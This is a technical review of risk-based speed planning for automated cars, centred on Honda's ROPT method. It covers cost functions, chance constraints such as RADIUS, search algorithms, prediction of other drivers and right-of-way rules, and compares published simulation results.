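If the first accident is only a scrape that leaves the car rolling towards the second, the actual expected damage is 50.5, but the planner would still prefer the plan with the scrape.

The cost function shows when this can happen. Suppose a plan gets an extra accident with a small event rate ε, lasting for a short time Δt around the moment s. The total cost then changes by

ε × Δt × S(s) × (D − C_later)

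where D is the damage of the extra accident and C_later is the expected cost of everything after it, provided nothing has happened before. The extra accident makes the plan cheaper whenever D is smaller than C_later. In ordinary driving, C_later is a few cents or negative and even a scratch costs hundreds of euros, so ROPT avoids the scratch. But if the car faces a 10% chance of a crash that would cost a million euros, C_later is 100,000 euros. Scraping a parked car for 2,000 euros on the way then looks like a bargain, even if it doesn't slow the car down at all.

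The survival function discounts discomfort as well as the travel reward. Puphal and colleagues put it into the benefit so that dangerous plans would score lower, which works while the benefit is positive. When a plan involves hard braking, the discomfort can exceed the travel reward, and an earlier danger then reduces the penalty for discomfort. This should rarely change a decision, because discomfort costs cents and crashes cost thousands of euros.

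In the 2019 version, Puphal and colleagues set the damage to zero if the cars could not physically collide. As the formulas stand, the event rate for that impossible collision still lowers the survival function, which reduces the cost assigned to any real danger that follows. Setting the event rate to zero as well would fix this.

Minor accidents that can actually happen need a different correction. Müller's method counts later crashes in the severity of the first. The scrape in the example above would then have a severity of 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51, and the total would be the correct 50.5. Studies he cites suggest that the problem is common. About 24% of crashes in an American database led to at least one more, and in about 18% of cases the worst injury did not come from the first impact.

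His model predicts the second crash in three steps:

1. Conservation of momentum gives the speed and direction of each vehicle after the first impact.
2. The angle between that direction and the lane, together with the speed, gives the distance that the vehicle will stray sideways. The further it strays, the more likely the driver is to lose control.
3. A vehicle out of control brakes at a constant rate and may hit something before it stops or the driver recovers. The model assumes a fixed number of obstacles per metre and treats each as a wall.

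This adds back the general risk of a second crash, but not the risk from the particular lorry the car is sliding towards, because the model spreads all obstacles, including other vehicles, evenly around the car. It would therefore correct the example only if the second crash were about as likely as on an average stretch of road.

A planner could instead use a separate survival function for grave accidents that falls only when an earlier event would stop the car. This also gives 50.5 in the example and still accounts for the particular lorry. But engineers would have to decide which crashes stop a car, and the planner would overestimate the risk whenever a scrape did prevent the later crash. The discount on discomfort is easier to fix. If the planner discounted benefits by the escape rate alone, danger would no longer reduce the penalty for hard braking. The planner would then count a few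 cents of benefit for travelling on after a crash, which is too little to matter.

### Whose harm counts

A planner has to combine each person's estimated chance of injury into one number, and Müller compares three ways of doing this. Adding up the chances is the simplest, but it treats a near-certain injury to one person the same as about half that chance for each of two people. He also reads the German ethics commission's report on automated driving as forbidding such sums. Taking only the highest chance protects the person in most danger but ignores everyone else. He chooses the third method, which uses the chance that at least one person is injured.

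| Chances of injury for two people | Sum | Highest | At least one injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 90% and 80% | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

His choice also has a drawback, because it gives little weight to the others once one person is very likely to be injured. In the last two rows, the second person's chance of injury rises from 10% to 80%, but the result rises only from 0.91 to 0.98. Müller presents the rule as a proposal and would rather leave the decision to society than to programmers.

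*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) approaches the question from the other road users' side. It notes that the two parties to a possible crash can face different risks because the crash may hurt one of them more, as when a car hits a cyclist, or because they may know different things. For example, a driver can see the slower car she is overtaking, but that car's driver can't see her when she is in his blind spot.

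Their planner estimates the risk to the ego vehicle from every other road user, and the risk to each of them from the ego vehicle, at each moment of a plan. It discounts these risks over the plan and averages them over the other road users to get an egoistic cost (risk to the ego vehicle) and an altruistic cost (risk to the others). The collective cost is the mean of the two. The planner minimises one of these three costs together with deviations from its intended path and speed.

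The planner can't determine how well other drivers predict the ego vehicle's movements. Tolksdorf and colleagues assumed that other drivers expect roughly what the ego vehicle plans to do, and manually set the uncertainty around that expectation to low, moderate or high. They simulated 683 scenarios of T-junctions, merging lanes and a motorway. They ran each one seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two costs.

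Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner reduced the risk cost for every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the ego vehicle's by 7.5% to 8.7%. The purely altruistic planner had the highest total risk, because it put the ego vehicle in much more danger without consistently protecting other road users better than the collective planner did.

In one scenario, the ego vehicle had to turn left at a T-junction. The egoistic planner turned in front of an approaching car, while the other two planners stopped to let it pass. In a merging scenario, the collective planner took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and a wider gap further back when they could not.

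Tolksdorf and colleagues conclude that considering others can also help the ego vehicle travel efficiently, but the evidence for this is weak. With low uncertainty, the collective planner covered 94.2 metres on average in the merging scenarios, against 92.6 for the egoistic planner, but it covered slightly less distance than the egoistic planner at T-junctions and on the motorway.

The safety improvement is larger, but it is a reduction in modelled risk rather than in crashes or injuries. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty themselves, so we can't tell from the simulations how unequal risks are in real traffic. A driver who can't see the ego vehicle matters mainly because he might swerve or brake in surprise, but the simulations leave this out because the other road users follow fixed trajectories whatever the ego vehicle does.

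The collective cost is also a sum of everyone's risk, the kind of total that Müller rejects. Minimising it can mean accepting a large risk for one cyclist in exchange for small reductions in risk for several car drivers. Tolksdorf and colleagues show that it matters whose risk the planner counts, but their method doesn't determine how to divide that risk fairly.

### Putting a price or a limit on risk

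ROPT gives every risk a monetary cost and sets no upper limit on the risk the car may accept, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any risk. In the stop-line example, a travel reward of 10 euros per kilometre would make the car go even if the collision were more than four times as likely.

A chance constraint does. It forbids any plan whose accident probability exceeds a fixed limit ε, and the planner picks the best of the remaining plans by speed, comfort or whatever else its cost function contains:

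minimise the cost, subject to P(collision) ≤ ε

Kolekar and colleagues' model of human driving has a softer limit, in which the driver steers away or slows down when the risk exceeds a threshold.

If a planner limits collision risk but leaves it out of the cost function, it treats all plans below the limit as equally safe. With a limit of 5%, it will choose a plan with a 4.9% chance of collision over one with a 0.1% chance if the riskier plan is slightly faster. A limit on probability also does not account for how severe a collision would be, and in dense traffic every available plan may exceed the limit.

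#### RADIUS

Robot planners have used chance constraints since at least 2011. In *RADIUS*, Liu, Adu and colleagues (2023) designed a real-time version for cars that covers whole time intervals instead of isolated moments, so it also counts the risk of a collision between those moments.

Before driving starts, the program calculates the area of road the car could occupy during each short interval of a manoeuvre, such as a lane change or a left turn. This area allows for errors the car may make in following its plan. Every manoeuvre ends with the car braking to a standstill.

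On the road, the planner receives a probability density for the position of every other vehicle. For each one, it enlarges the ego vehicle's area by the size of the other vehicle and covers the enlarged area with small triangles. In each triangle, it replaces the density with a simple curved surface that never lies below it and whose integral can be computed exactly. It sums these integrals over all triangles, vehicles and time intervals, and the total must stay below ε.

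The total can never be too low, but it can be too high, because it counts a future once for every interval in which the cars overlap. For a single vehicle and interval, the estimate was on average 0.7 percentage points higher than the result of a simulation with a million samples, while two older methods were off by about 18 percentage points.

If the planner finds no permitted plan within 3 seconds, the car carries out the braking manoeuvre at the end of its previous plan, which has already passed the check. Liu and colleagues count a stationary car as safe, because it can't be at fault for a collision.

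In a comparison, RADIUS and three other planners each drove 10,000 runs on a kilometre of simulated three-lane highway with 5 to 25 moving vehicles and three stationary obstacles. The risk limit was 5% for every planner except REFINE, which has no limit and avoids every place where another vehicle might plausibly be.

| Planner | Finished | Crashed | Stopped on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIUS | 80.3% | 0.8% | 18.9% |
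| REFINE | 61.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| CCPBA, an older chance-constraint method | 44.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| Cantelli MPC, which has no emergency stop | 25.6% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

RADIUS finished far more often than the other planners and crashed much less often than its limit allowed, but it stopped on the highway in almost one run in five. A car standing in a lane is a serious danger to the traffic behind it, although Liu and colleagues describe these as safe stops. A planner that included risk in its cost function could weigh the danger of stopping against the danger of driving on.

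Cantelli MPC had no emergency stop, so when it found no permitted plan, it kept its speed and continued searching, and sometimes hit the vehicle in front.

The limit applies to each plan separately, so it doesn't cap the risk of a whole journey. If a car followed 20 independent plans, each with a collision risk at a 5% limit, its chance of at least one collision would be 64%. RADIUS stays well below that figure because its risk estimates are conservative.

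Choosing a limit also implies a price, even if nobody writes it down. Liu and colleagues varied ε in 1,000 simulated left turns across oncoming traffic:

| Limit ε | Crashes | Average time for a successful turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0% | 8.9 s |
| 5% | 0.1% | 8.8 s |
| 10% | 0.5% | 8.2 s |
| 20% | 1.3% | 6.1 s |
| 50% | 4.4% | 5.9 s |

Raising the limit from 10% to 20% saves about 2.1 seconds per turn and causes eight more crashes in 1,000 turns, which is about four and a half minutes saved per additional crash. Hardly anyone would accept this trade if it were stated in minutes per crash, but a limit of 20% doesn't look so different from one of 10%.

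#### Combining limits and prices

A strict limit on collision risk often makes a planner more cautious than it needs to be, because the planner overestimates the risk. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues, 2023) found this with a mobile robot among simulated pedestrians. With six pedestrians and a 5% limit, the highest collision probability at any step was 0.9%, yet the robot froze in 16% of runs.

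They therefore ran three planners side by side, with limits of 5%, 10% and 20%. A separate program measured the collision probability of each plan. Among the plans that measured below 5%, the robot followed the one from the planner with the highest limit. If there were none, it braked. The robot now froze in 5% of runs and crossed in 16.1 seconds instead of 18.2. With ten pedestrians, freezing fell from 21% to 10%, and neither version hit anyone in 100 runs.

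In a harder test, ten pedestrians could suddenly turn diagonally. The combined planner hit someone in 2% of runs, the strictest planner in 1% and the loosest in 8%. Each planner had 100 runs, so the difference between 1% and 2% is a single run. Mustafa and colleagues measure risk as the highest probability of hitting any one pedestrian at any one moment, so the chance of a collision during the whole plan can be well above 5%.

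This method combines several limits, but its cost function has no risk term. Janssen and colleagues' switching planner comes closer to using risk as both a limit and a cost, with a risk threshold for the handover and a risk term in the controller's cost.

Müller ranks a planner's goals in four levels: avoiding severe injuries, avoiding any crash, obeying traffic rules, and progress and comfort. A planner can follow this ranking strictly, ignoring lower goals while a higher one is at stake, or it can combine all the goals in a weighted sum, with much larger weights for the higher ones. Müller uses weights, so in principle a large enough gain in comfort could still outweigh a small risk of injury.

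A planner could also discard all plans above a risk limit and choose the one with the lowest C from the rest. It would then again prefer a plan with a 0.1% risk to one with a 4.9% risk at nearly the same speed. If no plan met the limit, it would pick the one with the lowest integral risk instead of automatically braking. For the car at the stop line, the limit would rule out a reckless gap whatever the value of time. If the car had already pulled out and another was closing in from behind, it could accelerate away, whereas RADIUS might stop in the other car's path. However, the limit would need a real accident probability, which ROPT's collision score does not provide.

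## How the Risk Optimization Method searches for a manoeuvre

The cost function C = R − B can score any velocity profile, but there are infinitely many profiles to score. ROPT narrows the choice by describing a profile with three numbers (in 2018) or five (in 2019), then adjusts those numbers to lower C. In each planning cycle, once it has predicted the other cars' movements, it goes through four steps:

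1. Collect the candidate profiles: the one chosen last time, shifted in time, several new starting profiles, and three fixed ones.
2. Turn each profile into a trajectory and calculate its cost.
3. Adjust the numbers behind the profiles that aren't fixed and score them again. Stop when each cost meets a set threshold or, in the 2019 version, after a maximum number of rounds.
4. Drive one time step of the cheapest profile, then start again.

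In the original version, the other cars' predicted movements don't depend on the ego vehicle's plan, so the program can compute them once per cycle and use them for every profile. But it has to score the profile again each time one of the profile's numbers changes. The 2019 version evaluates the cost at 0.05-second intervals along the plan, so a 10-second plan needs 200 overlap scores for each of the other cars.

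### Why a downhill search gets stuck

Suppose the ego vehicle at the stop line has to drive through a quarter circle with a radius of 10 metres, which is 15.7 metres long. Another car on the main road is 70 metres from the end of the bend and approaching it at 10 metres per second. The ego vehicle starts at once, accelerates steadily to 10 metres per second and then holds that speed, so the planner only has to choose the acceleration.

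| Steady acceleration (m/s²) | Speed at the end of the bend (m/s) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Stays at the stop line, no danger |
| 0.7 | 4.7 | Collides as it enters the main road |
| 1.15 | 6.0 | Joins with 11 m between the cars' centres |
| 2 | 7.9 | Exceeds a grip limit of 5 m/s² in the bend |

The cost function here has two separate solutions, waiting or accelerating at about 1.15 m/s², and the accelerations between them lead to a collision. Such a function is called non-convex, and each of its low points is a local minimum. A search that only moves downhill ends at the local minimum below its starting point. If it starts at 1.5 m/s², it settles near 1.15 m/s², even though waiting would be safer. A second car on the main road adds another solution, joining between the two cars, and another range of accelerations leading to a collision that the search would have to cross to reach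 it.

The Foresighted Driver Model follows the gradient of the cost downhill (gradient descent) to find one acceleration or deceleration. According to Puphal and colleagues, this is usually enough when there is only one source of risk, such as a car ahead or a bend. At a merge, the model would stop at the local minimum that the bend creates, which is the table's plan with 11 metres between the cars. Accelerating harder would leave more room behind, but the risk in the bend rises first.

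The table contains no good profile for this situation, so a better search wouldn't help much. A profile with two separate accelerations works better. The ego vehicle can reach 6 metres per second after 2.5 seconds, hold that speed until the bend ends at 3.9 seconds, and then accelerate to 10 metres per second by 6.4 seconds. It takes the bend no faster than with the steady acceleration of 1.15 m/s², but joins with 26 metres between the cars instead of 11.

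### The earlier tree search

Damerow and Eggert's tree search can produce such a profile. It searches a risk map that plots risk against speed and distance along the path. The algorithm, RRT* (an improved version of the rapidly exploring random tree), starts from the car's present speed, picks random points on the map and grows the nearest branch towards each one. It also reconnects branches whenever it finds a lower-cost route. Eggert and colleagues used it to minimise the sum of risk and travel cost, averaged over the distance driven. Travel cost rises with the gap between actual and desired speed.

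Given enough samples, RRT* converges to the lowest-cost route on the whole map, which ROPT's search can't guarantee. But the tree grows one short piece at a time, and each piece can have a different acceleration. Puphal and colleagues found that this made it hard to restrict the result to a simple manoeuvre such as "accelerate, hold, accelerate again".

The best route on the map may also not be the best in reality. Eggert and colleagues calculated the map from a set of predicted drives, each heading for one target speed. A route that mixes speeds reaches the same place at a different time. For example, a car that drives at 10 metres per second covers 50 metres in 5 seconds, but if it drives the first half at 5 metres per second, it needs 7.5 seconds. It passes the 50-metre mark at 10 metres per second in both cases, so the map assigns the same risk, although a crossing car driving at 10 metres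 per second would have moved 25 metres in the extra 2.5 seconds. Eggert and colleagues argue that small deviations from the predicted drives don't change the map much. That is reasonable for gentle corrections, but less so for a car that waits and then goes. ROPT avoids the problem by simulating every profile from the start.

### Two ramps and the Nelder-Mead method

The 2018 version describes a profile by the final speeds of two successive ramps and the time at which the second ramp begins. Each ramp is a steady change of speed over 2.5 seconds. The profile above becomes (6 m/s, 10 m/s, 3.9 s).

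ROPT improves these numbers with the Nelder-Mead method, which compares costs without calculating a gradient. Because there are three numbers to adjust, the method keeps four profiles at a time and repeatedly replaces the worst. Suppose the worst is (4, 8, 2.5) and the other three average (5, 9, 3.0). The method moves from the worst profile to that average, then the same distance again in the same direction, which gives (6, 10, 3.5). If this new profile is the best so far, the method tries going further in that direction. If it is still poor, the method tries a shorter step, and if that fails too, it moves the other three profiles towards the best one. The four profiles gradually move towards lower costs and close in on a low point.

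Nelder-Mead is a local search, so like gradient descent it can get stuck in a local minimum. Puphal and colleagues make this less likely by running several searches in parallel, each from a different starting speed profile. Both ramps in a starting profile end at the same speed, and the profiles' end speeds are evenly spaced between 2 metres per second and the maximum. A search that starts from a slow profile may lead to a plan that joins behind a car, and one that starts from a fast profile may lead to a plan that joins in front.

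None of these starting profiles keeps the vehicle stationary, but one of the three fixed profiles does. ROPT scores all three fixed profiles regardless of the search results, so the profile it chooses can never have a higher cost than the best of them. This matters most for braking, which shouldn't depend on a search finding it in an emergency.

The program adds a penalty to the cost of profiles that break the limits on speed or acceleration, rather than strictly forbidding them. This pushes the search back towards plans the car can drive.

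#### Continuing the previous plan

If ROPT chose the same profile in the previous cycle, it continues the search from that result, after shifting the ramps earlier by the time that has passed. After half a second, the first ramp in the example has 2 seconds left instead of 2.5, and the second begins in 3.4 seconds instead of 3.9. When the car has driven for the duration of a full ramp, ROPT inserts a new one.

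Without this shift, the car would never carry out its plan. In each cycle, the planner would again allow 2.5 seconds to reach 6 metres per second, starting from a slightly higher speed, so the acceleration would decrease as the car sped up. With very frequent replanning, the car would be travelling at only 3.8 metres per second after 2.5 seconds.

The shift also saves computation, because the old plan is usually still close to a good one. But it makes the search start in the same low point every time. If a better gap opens elsewhere, the search can find it only through the other starting profiles or the fixed ones.

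### Four segments and Powell's method

Two ramps are too few for some manoeuvres. For example, a car that has to wait, take a bend and then match the speed of the traffic needs three changes in its profile. The 2018 version can handle this by standing still and replanning until a gap opens, but it can't represent the whole manoeuvre in advance.

In 2019, Puphal and colleagues therefore used four segments of 2.5 seconds, each with its own end speed. They describe this freedom as necessary for overcoming local minima. An extra parameter can help the search leave a local minimum, as the second ramp did in the example, but it also gives the search more to explore. The profile also lost some flexibility, because the program no longer adjusts when a ramp begins.

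The fifth number is a lag at the start of the plan. A car can't change its acceleration instantly. From zero acceleration, it takes about 0.4 seconds to reach full braking and about 0.8 seconds to reach full engine acceleration. The program therefore lets the current acceleration continue briefly and blends it into the first segment. A longer lag makes the change gentler, so the search can balance comfort against a faster reaction.

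The published formula for this blend must contain a mistake. At the start of the plan, it gives the current speed plus the lag times the current acceleration, when it should give only the current speed. For a car accelerating at 2 m/s² with a lag of 0.8 seconds, the plan would begin 1.6 m/s too fast.

The speed curve still has corners where the later segments meet, and acceleration would jump there. The program rounds them off with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each speed with a weighted average of the speeds around it. It then recalculates acceleration and jerk from the smoothed curve, so the comfort terms apply to a movement the car could make. The program could use smooth polynomials instead, but it would have to solve a system of equations to turn the five numbers into a curve.

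#### How Powell's method works

Powell's method also needs no gradients. It changes one number at a time, looking for the value with the lowest cost. To find that value, it calculates the cost at three points, fits a parabola through them, and takes the parabola's lowest point. If end speeds of 6, 8 and 10 metres per second cost 5, 2 and 3 cents, the parabola is lowest at 8.5 metres per second. The method then calculates the cost at that speed and can fit a new parabola around it.

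Changing one number at a time is slow when the numbers depend on each other. For example, a higher speed after the first segment may improve the manoeuvre only if the second segment changes too. After a round through all the numbers, Powell's method therefore adds the direction of the overall change to the directions it searches.

A parabola approximates the cost well near a single low point but poorly across two. If the three points represent joining in front of a car, hitting it and joining behind it, the parabola opens downwards and has no lowest point. Practical versions first look for three points where the middle one has the lowest cost, which keeps the search within one solution.

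ROPT usually finds a suitable manoeuvre in fewer than 20 cycles of this search, and the program stops the search after a fixed number of cycles if it hasn't found one. If a cycle means one round through all five numbers, with at least three cost calculations for each, 20 cycles require at least 300 calculations. Each calculation covers 200 moments, so every starting profile requires at least 60,000 overlap scores per other car.

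#### The rule against switching plans

Two plans, such as going now and waiting, can have nearly the same cost. Small measurement errors could then make the planner switch between them several times a second, and the car would jerk forward and brake. The 2019 version therefore switches to a different profile only when the new one has been better by both an absolute and a relative margin for a set time.

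The program presumably compares the two profiles' total cost, although Puphal and colleagues write that it compares their risk. Comparing risk alone would keep the car at the stop line forever, because pulling out is nearly always riskier than standing still.

The car can still react in the meantime, because the search keeps adjusting the current profile. However, the rule delays a change to a completely different manoeuvre, and in dense traffic the gap may have closed by then.

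### The limits of the design

ROPT plans only speed, so it can stop behind a lorry parked in the lane but can't steer around it. If an oncoming car drifts across the centre line, ROPT can brake, although moving half a metre aside might be better.

Fixing the path keeps the problem small enough for a search over five numbers. Adding a sideways position at the end of each segment would bring the total to nine, and passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right would again be separate solutions.

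The search also does not guarantee a global optimum, the profile with the lowest cost of all. Starting from several profiles makes a bad result less likely, but there may be a better profile that none of them leads to. The search can also stop before it reaches the optimum, because it ends once the cost meets the threshold. If the search misses a good gap while the car is at the stop line, the car only loses time, provided ROPT calculates that waiting has a lower cost. After the car has pulled out, missing an escape could be dangerous, and the fixed profiles for braking and accelerating are then the only plans ROPT is certain to consider.

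### Other ways to search

#### Scoring a fixed set of plans

Honda's later Risk Maps planner drops the optimisation. Puphal and colleagues spread target speeds evenly between zero and the maximum and score one speed profile for each. In each profile, the car accelerates or brakes to the target speed and then holds it. On the test car, the planner scored 21 profiles on each of two paths, one staying in lane and one changing lane, and chose the one with the lowest cost out of the 42.

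The program makes the second path by blending the centre line of one lane into that of the next. In the tests, the lane change began after 1 second and lasted 3 seconds. This gives the planner a simple form of steering, but it can only choose between paths that the program has already drawn.

This search scores every option, so it can't get stuck, and it always takes the same time. The whole system, including the sensors, ran at about 10 cycles per second. Puphal and colleagues calculated risk 12 seconds ahead, so with steps of 0.05 seconds, 42 profiles would need about 10,000 overlap scores per other car, a sixth of the estimate for a single ROPT search. The other car in the 2019 simulations also chose among 21 profiles in this way, using the same cost function as ROPT.

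But the fixed set contains only single ramps. For the merge in the table, its best plan for going would be close to the one that leaves 11 metres between the cars, and it would not include the one that leaves 26. Adding more ramps soon requires too much computation, because 21 speeds for each of four segments make 194,481 profiles. ROPT's optimiser is worth its extra complexity when a manoeuvre needs several changes of speed.

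The test car also changed its advice only after a new option had been better for 2 seconds, in which the car covers about 17 metres at the test speed of 30 km/h. Puphal and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the output from sensor noise makes the system slower to respond to real changes.

#### Gradient-based solvers

A gradient shows how to change all the numbers at once, so gradient-based solvers can handle hundreds of them, such as a separate acceleration and steering angle for every tenth of a second. But these solvers need a smooth risk function, such as Steppich and Gerdts's spline surface.

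ROPT's cost function isn't smooth everywhere because its comfort term contains |a|, which has a kink at zero acceleration, i.e. when the car holds its speed. Müller squares the acceleration, which removes the kink. A smooth cost function can still have local minima, so these solvers need a good starting point.

#### Random control sequences

Some planners draw hundreds or thousands of random sequences of accelerations and steering angles, simulate each one, and average them, giving most of the weight to those with the lowest cost. This method needs only a cost for each sequence, so the risk function can have kinks and jumps. Evaluating 1,000 sequences at 200 moments each would require 200,000 overlap scores per other car, but a graphics processor can calculate many at once.

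Averaging can fail when there are two separate solutions. With the two-ramp profile, the ego vehicle can safely go at once or wait 6 seconds and join behind the other car. If it waits 3 seconds, it collides. An average of the safe plans can be close to the one that collides.

| Search method | What it needs from the risk function | Computation per cycle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of plans (Risk Maps) | A value for each plan | 42 plans, always the same | Misses any plan outside the set |
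| ROPT, 2019 | A value for each plan, without too many jumps | About 300 plans per starting profile | Can settle in a local minimum |
| Tree search (RRT*) | A value for each point on a map | Grows with the accuracy required | Hard to restrict to simple manoeuvres |
| Gradient-based solver | A smooth function with a useful slope | Often tens of iterations | Can settle in a local minimum |
| Random control sequences | A value for each sequence | Hundreds or thousands of sequences | Can average two safe plans into a bad one |

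The number of plans matters more when the risk calculation is slow. With the three-circle method by Tolksdorf and colleagues, scoring plans one after another would take 1.8 seconds per surrounding car for 42 plans, 13 seconds for 300, and 43 seconds for 1,000.

#### Combining a broad and a local search

A broad search can also supply the starting point for a local one. *Predictive Forcefield Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles* (Hesse, 2012) first finds a rough trajectory with A*, a standard method for finding the path with the lowest total weight through a graph. Simulated forces then deform that trajectory to improve it, changing path and speed together. *Two-Stage Trajectory Planning for Automated Highway Driving* (Dorpmüller, 2025) combines sampled trajectories with numerical optimisation in a similar hierarchy for motorway driving.

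ROPT could use the same arrangement without changing its cost function. It could first evaluate the 21 Risk Maps profiles, which takes little compute, and then use Powell's method to refine the best profile from each separate low point in the cost. This would cover waiting, going in front and going behind more systematically than evenly spaced starting speeds do, but it wouldn't guarantee the global optimum.

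## Predicting other drivers and applying right of way

The plan with the lowest cost can still end in a crash if the other cars don't move as predicted. The original version of ROPT predicts that each one will keep its current speed along its path on the map.

Constant-speed prediction needs no training data, and *Digital-Twin Losses for Lane-Compliant Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* (2026) reports that it remains common in real-time vehicle software because it is simple and robust. It works reasonably well while cars follow one another in a lane, but *Trajectory Prediction for Vehicle Conflict Identification at Intersections* (2022) rejects it for intersections. Drivers there respond to the shape of the road, the traffic rules and one another, as *Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Behavior Prediction in Urban Environments* (2018) points out, and a constant-speed model includes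 none of these.

*A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections* (2021) measured prediction error for 60 recorded cars that met a yellow light. Assuming constant speed and heading gave an average error of 1.75 metres over 3 seconds. A method that first predicted the driver's intention had an error of 0.85 metres.

The prediction error averages 1.75 metres, but it grows quickly once a driver brakes. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and starts braking at 2 m/s² is 9 metres short of its predicted position after 3 seconds. After 5 seconds it has stopped, 25 metres short. With the values from the Lankershim Boulevard study, ROPT's ellipse has a standard deviation of 5.7 metres by then, so ordinary braking puts the car more than four standard deviations from its predicted position.

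Learned predictors can do better, but often over a shorter time. In *PRISA*, Bang, Abubakr and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor for a single site on tracks recorded there by roadside laser scanners. At a live intersection in Chattanooga, Tennessee, their system predicted 2.4 seconds ahead. A 10-second plan needs an assumption about what drivers will do after that, and traffic rules are an obvious source.

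### Who has to yield

The 2019 version of ROPT works out who has priority from the geometry of the two paths:

1. It lays a corridor along each car's path and finds the stretch where the corridors overlap.
2. If both cars are already on that stretch, it compares their positions to determine whether the other car is in front or behind.
3. If they have yet to meet, it compares the directions in which the two paths enter the shared stretch. This shows whether the other car is coming from the right or the left.

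A car in front has priority over one behind, and a car from the right has priority over one from the left. The second rule is the default at unmarked junctions in Germany and many other countries, and the program can reverse it where cars from the left have priority.

Applying right-before-left from road geometry alone would wrongly give priority to the car waiting at the stop line, because traffic on the main road comes from its left. The planner therefore has to read the stop line from a map or detect it with a camera. Puphal and colleagues acknowledge that traffic signs and the lane priorities stored in maps still have to be added.

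### Changing the prediction

Once ROPT knows who has priority, it changes two things. The first is how much a car that must yield contributes to the risk. ROPT multiplies that car's collision rate by a factor that falls with future time:

α(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (s − s_m)))

Here s_m is the time at which the factor reaches one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. The paper describes a decreasing curve, but its printed formula increases when k is positive, so the form here is corrected. With invented values of 3 seconds for s_m and 2 for k, a collision predicted 1 second ahead keeps 98% of its weight, and one predicted 5 seconds ahead keeps 2%. Until a predicted collision is close, ROPT therefore largely ignores a car that must yield.

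The discount starts later for crossing cars than for cars behind because a driver on another road is less likely to have noticed the ego vehicle. It applies in addition to the survival function. With Müller's escape rate of 0.25 per second, the two together would reduce the weight of the collision 5 seconds ahead to about 0.5% of its original value.

For crossing cars, ROPT also changes the predicted speed. It predicts that a car with priority will hold its speed briefly, then accelerate for a while and hold the new speed. The acceleration is strongest from a standstill and falls to zero at the speed limit. A car that must yield will also hold its speed at first, but then brake at a constant rate. ROPT caps all predicted speeds at the speed limit and at the highest speed the other car can manage in a bend.

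Predicting that a car with right of way will speed up makes the ego vehicle less likely to cut in front of it. The same prediction is less cautious when the ego vehicle plans to pass behind, because the other car may clear the junction later than predicted.

### When the other driver doesn't yield

The other driver may not have seen the ego vehicle or may not care about the rule. The delay before the predicted braking gives some protection against this danger.

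Suppose the ego vehicle has priority and a car is approaching from the left. Both are 40 metres from the crossing and travel at 10 metres per second. ROPT predicts that the other car will hold its speed for 1 second and then brake at 3 m/s². The car would stop after 26.7 metres, well short of the crossing, so the ego vehicle drives on.

If the other car doesn't brake, each new planning cycle again predicts one second of constant speed before braking. After 1.3 seconds the car is less than 26.7 metres from the crossing, so the predicted braking would no longer stop it in time, and the planner predicts a possible collision. The ego vehicle is then also 26.7 metres away and needs 16.7 metres to stop at 3 m/s², so it has 10 metres to spare. Without the delay, the planner would have kept predicting that the other car would stop until both were 16.7 metres away, leaving no margin.

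The discount must not cancel this protection. The collision is now 2.7 seconds ahead, and at that time the factor in the example is still about two thirds. Puphal and colleagues say engineers should set the delay and the discount so that no crash happens whether the other car brakes or accelerates.

There is also a legal reason not to ignore a car that must yield. The driver with priority can still share the blame for a crash if they accelerated or braked unreasonably, or failed to react.

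### The 2019 tests

Puphal and colleagues first tested ROPT against one other car with a fixed movement. They varied the other car's starting speed from 0 to 15 metres per second. After 1 second, it braked or accelerated for 3 seconds at a rate between −3 and 3 m/s².

In the car-following tests, the ego vehicle started 50 metres behind the other car at the same speed. When a fast leader braked hard, the ego vehicle settled at a headway of about 2 seconds. When the ego vehicle was in front instead, it let the follower's headway fall to about 1 second. The discount was meant to stop tailgaters from making the ego vehicle speed up, but it only partly worked, because the ego vehicle still sped up to match an accelerating follower.

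In the crossing tests, both cars started 40 metres from the shared area, with the ego vehicle at 10 metres per second. The ego vehicle went first when the other car was slow and second when the other car was fast. On average, it switched from going first to going second when the other car's speed was about 7 metres per second for a car from the right and 10 for a car from the left.

At constant speed, a car from the right at 7 metres per second would reach the junction 1.7 seconds after the ego vehicle, so ROPT gave way even to some cars that would have arrived later. A car from the left at 10 metres per second would arrive at the same time as the ego vehicle. ROPT therefore used its priority over cars from the left mainly when it would have arrived first anyway, and usually let faster ones go first. This is sensible defensive driving, but it is weaker than the legal rule.

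When it had priority, the ego vehicle sometimes accelerated to 17.5 m/s because it predicted that the other car would stop. At that speed, it needs 19 metres to stop even if it brakes at 8 m/s². When the other car sped up instead of yielding, the ego vehicle eventually stopped and let it pass, with the highest jerk in the tests.

#### Random crossings

The second test consisted of more than 2,000 simulated crossings with random road angles, lane widths, routes and speeds. The speed limit was 8.5 metres per second. In half of the runs, the other driver was inattentive and ignored the ego vehicle until the two vehicles' centres were 10 metres apart.

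The researchers measured how close the cars came using a two-dimensional headway. They stretched each car's outline forwards and backwards along its path by the distance the car covers in half of a time T. The headway is the smallest T at which the two outlines overlap. For two cars in the same lane at 8.5 metres per second, a headway of 0.5 seconds means a gap of about 4 metres.

This headway stayed above 0.5 seconds in all runs and above 1 second in at least 85%, whether or not the other driver was attentive. With attentive drivers, the ego vehicle's jerk stayed below 2 m/s³ in about 99% of runs. Most passengers accept up to 3 m/s³, and emergency manoeuvres commonly exceed 6 m/s³. With inattentive drivers, jerk was low to moderate in 90% of runs but reached 13 m/s³ in under 1%, where the ego vehicle braked fully to let the other car pass.

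The test is partly circular, because the other car used the same cost function as ROPT and so avoided the situations that ROPT rates as dangerous. Even the inattentive driver started to avoid the ego vehicle at 10 metres, whereas a real driver looking at a phone may never react.

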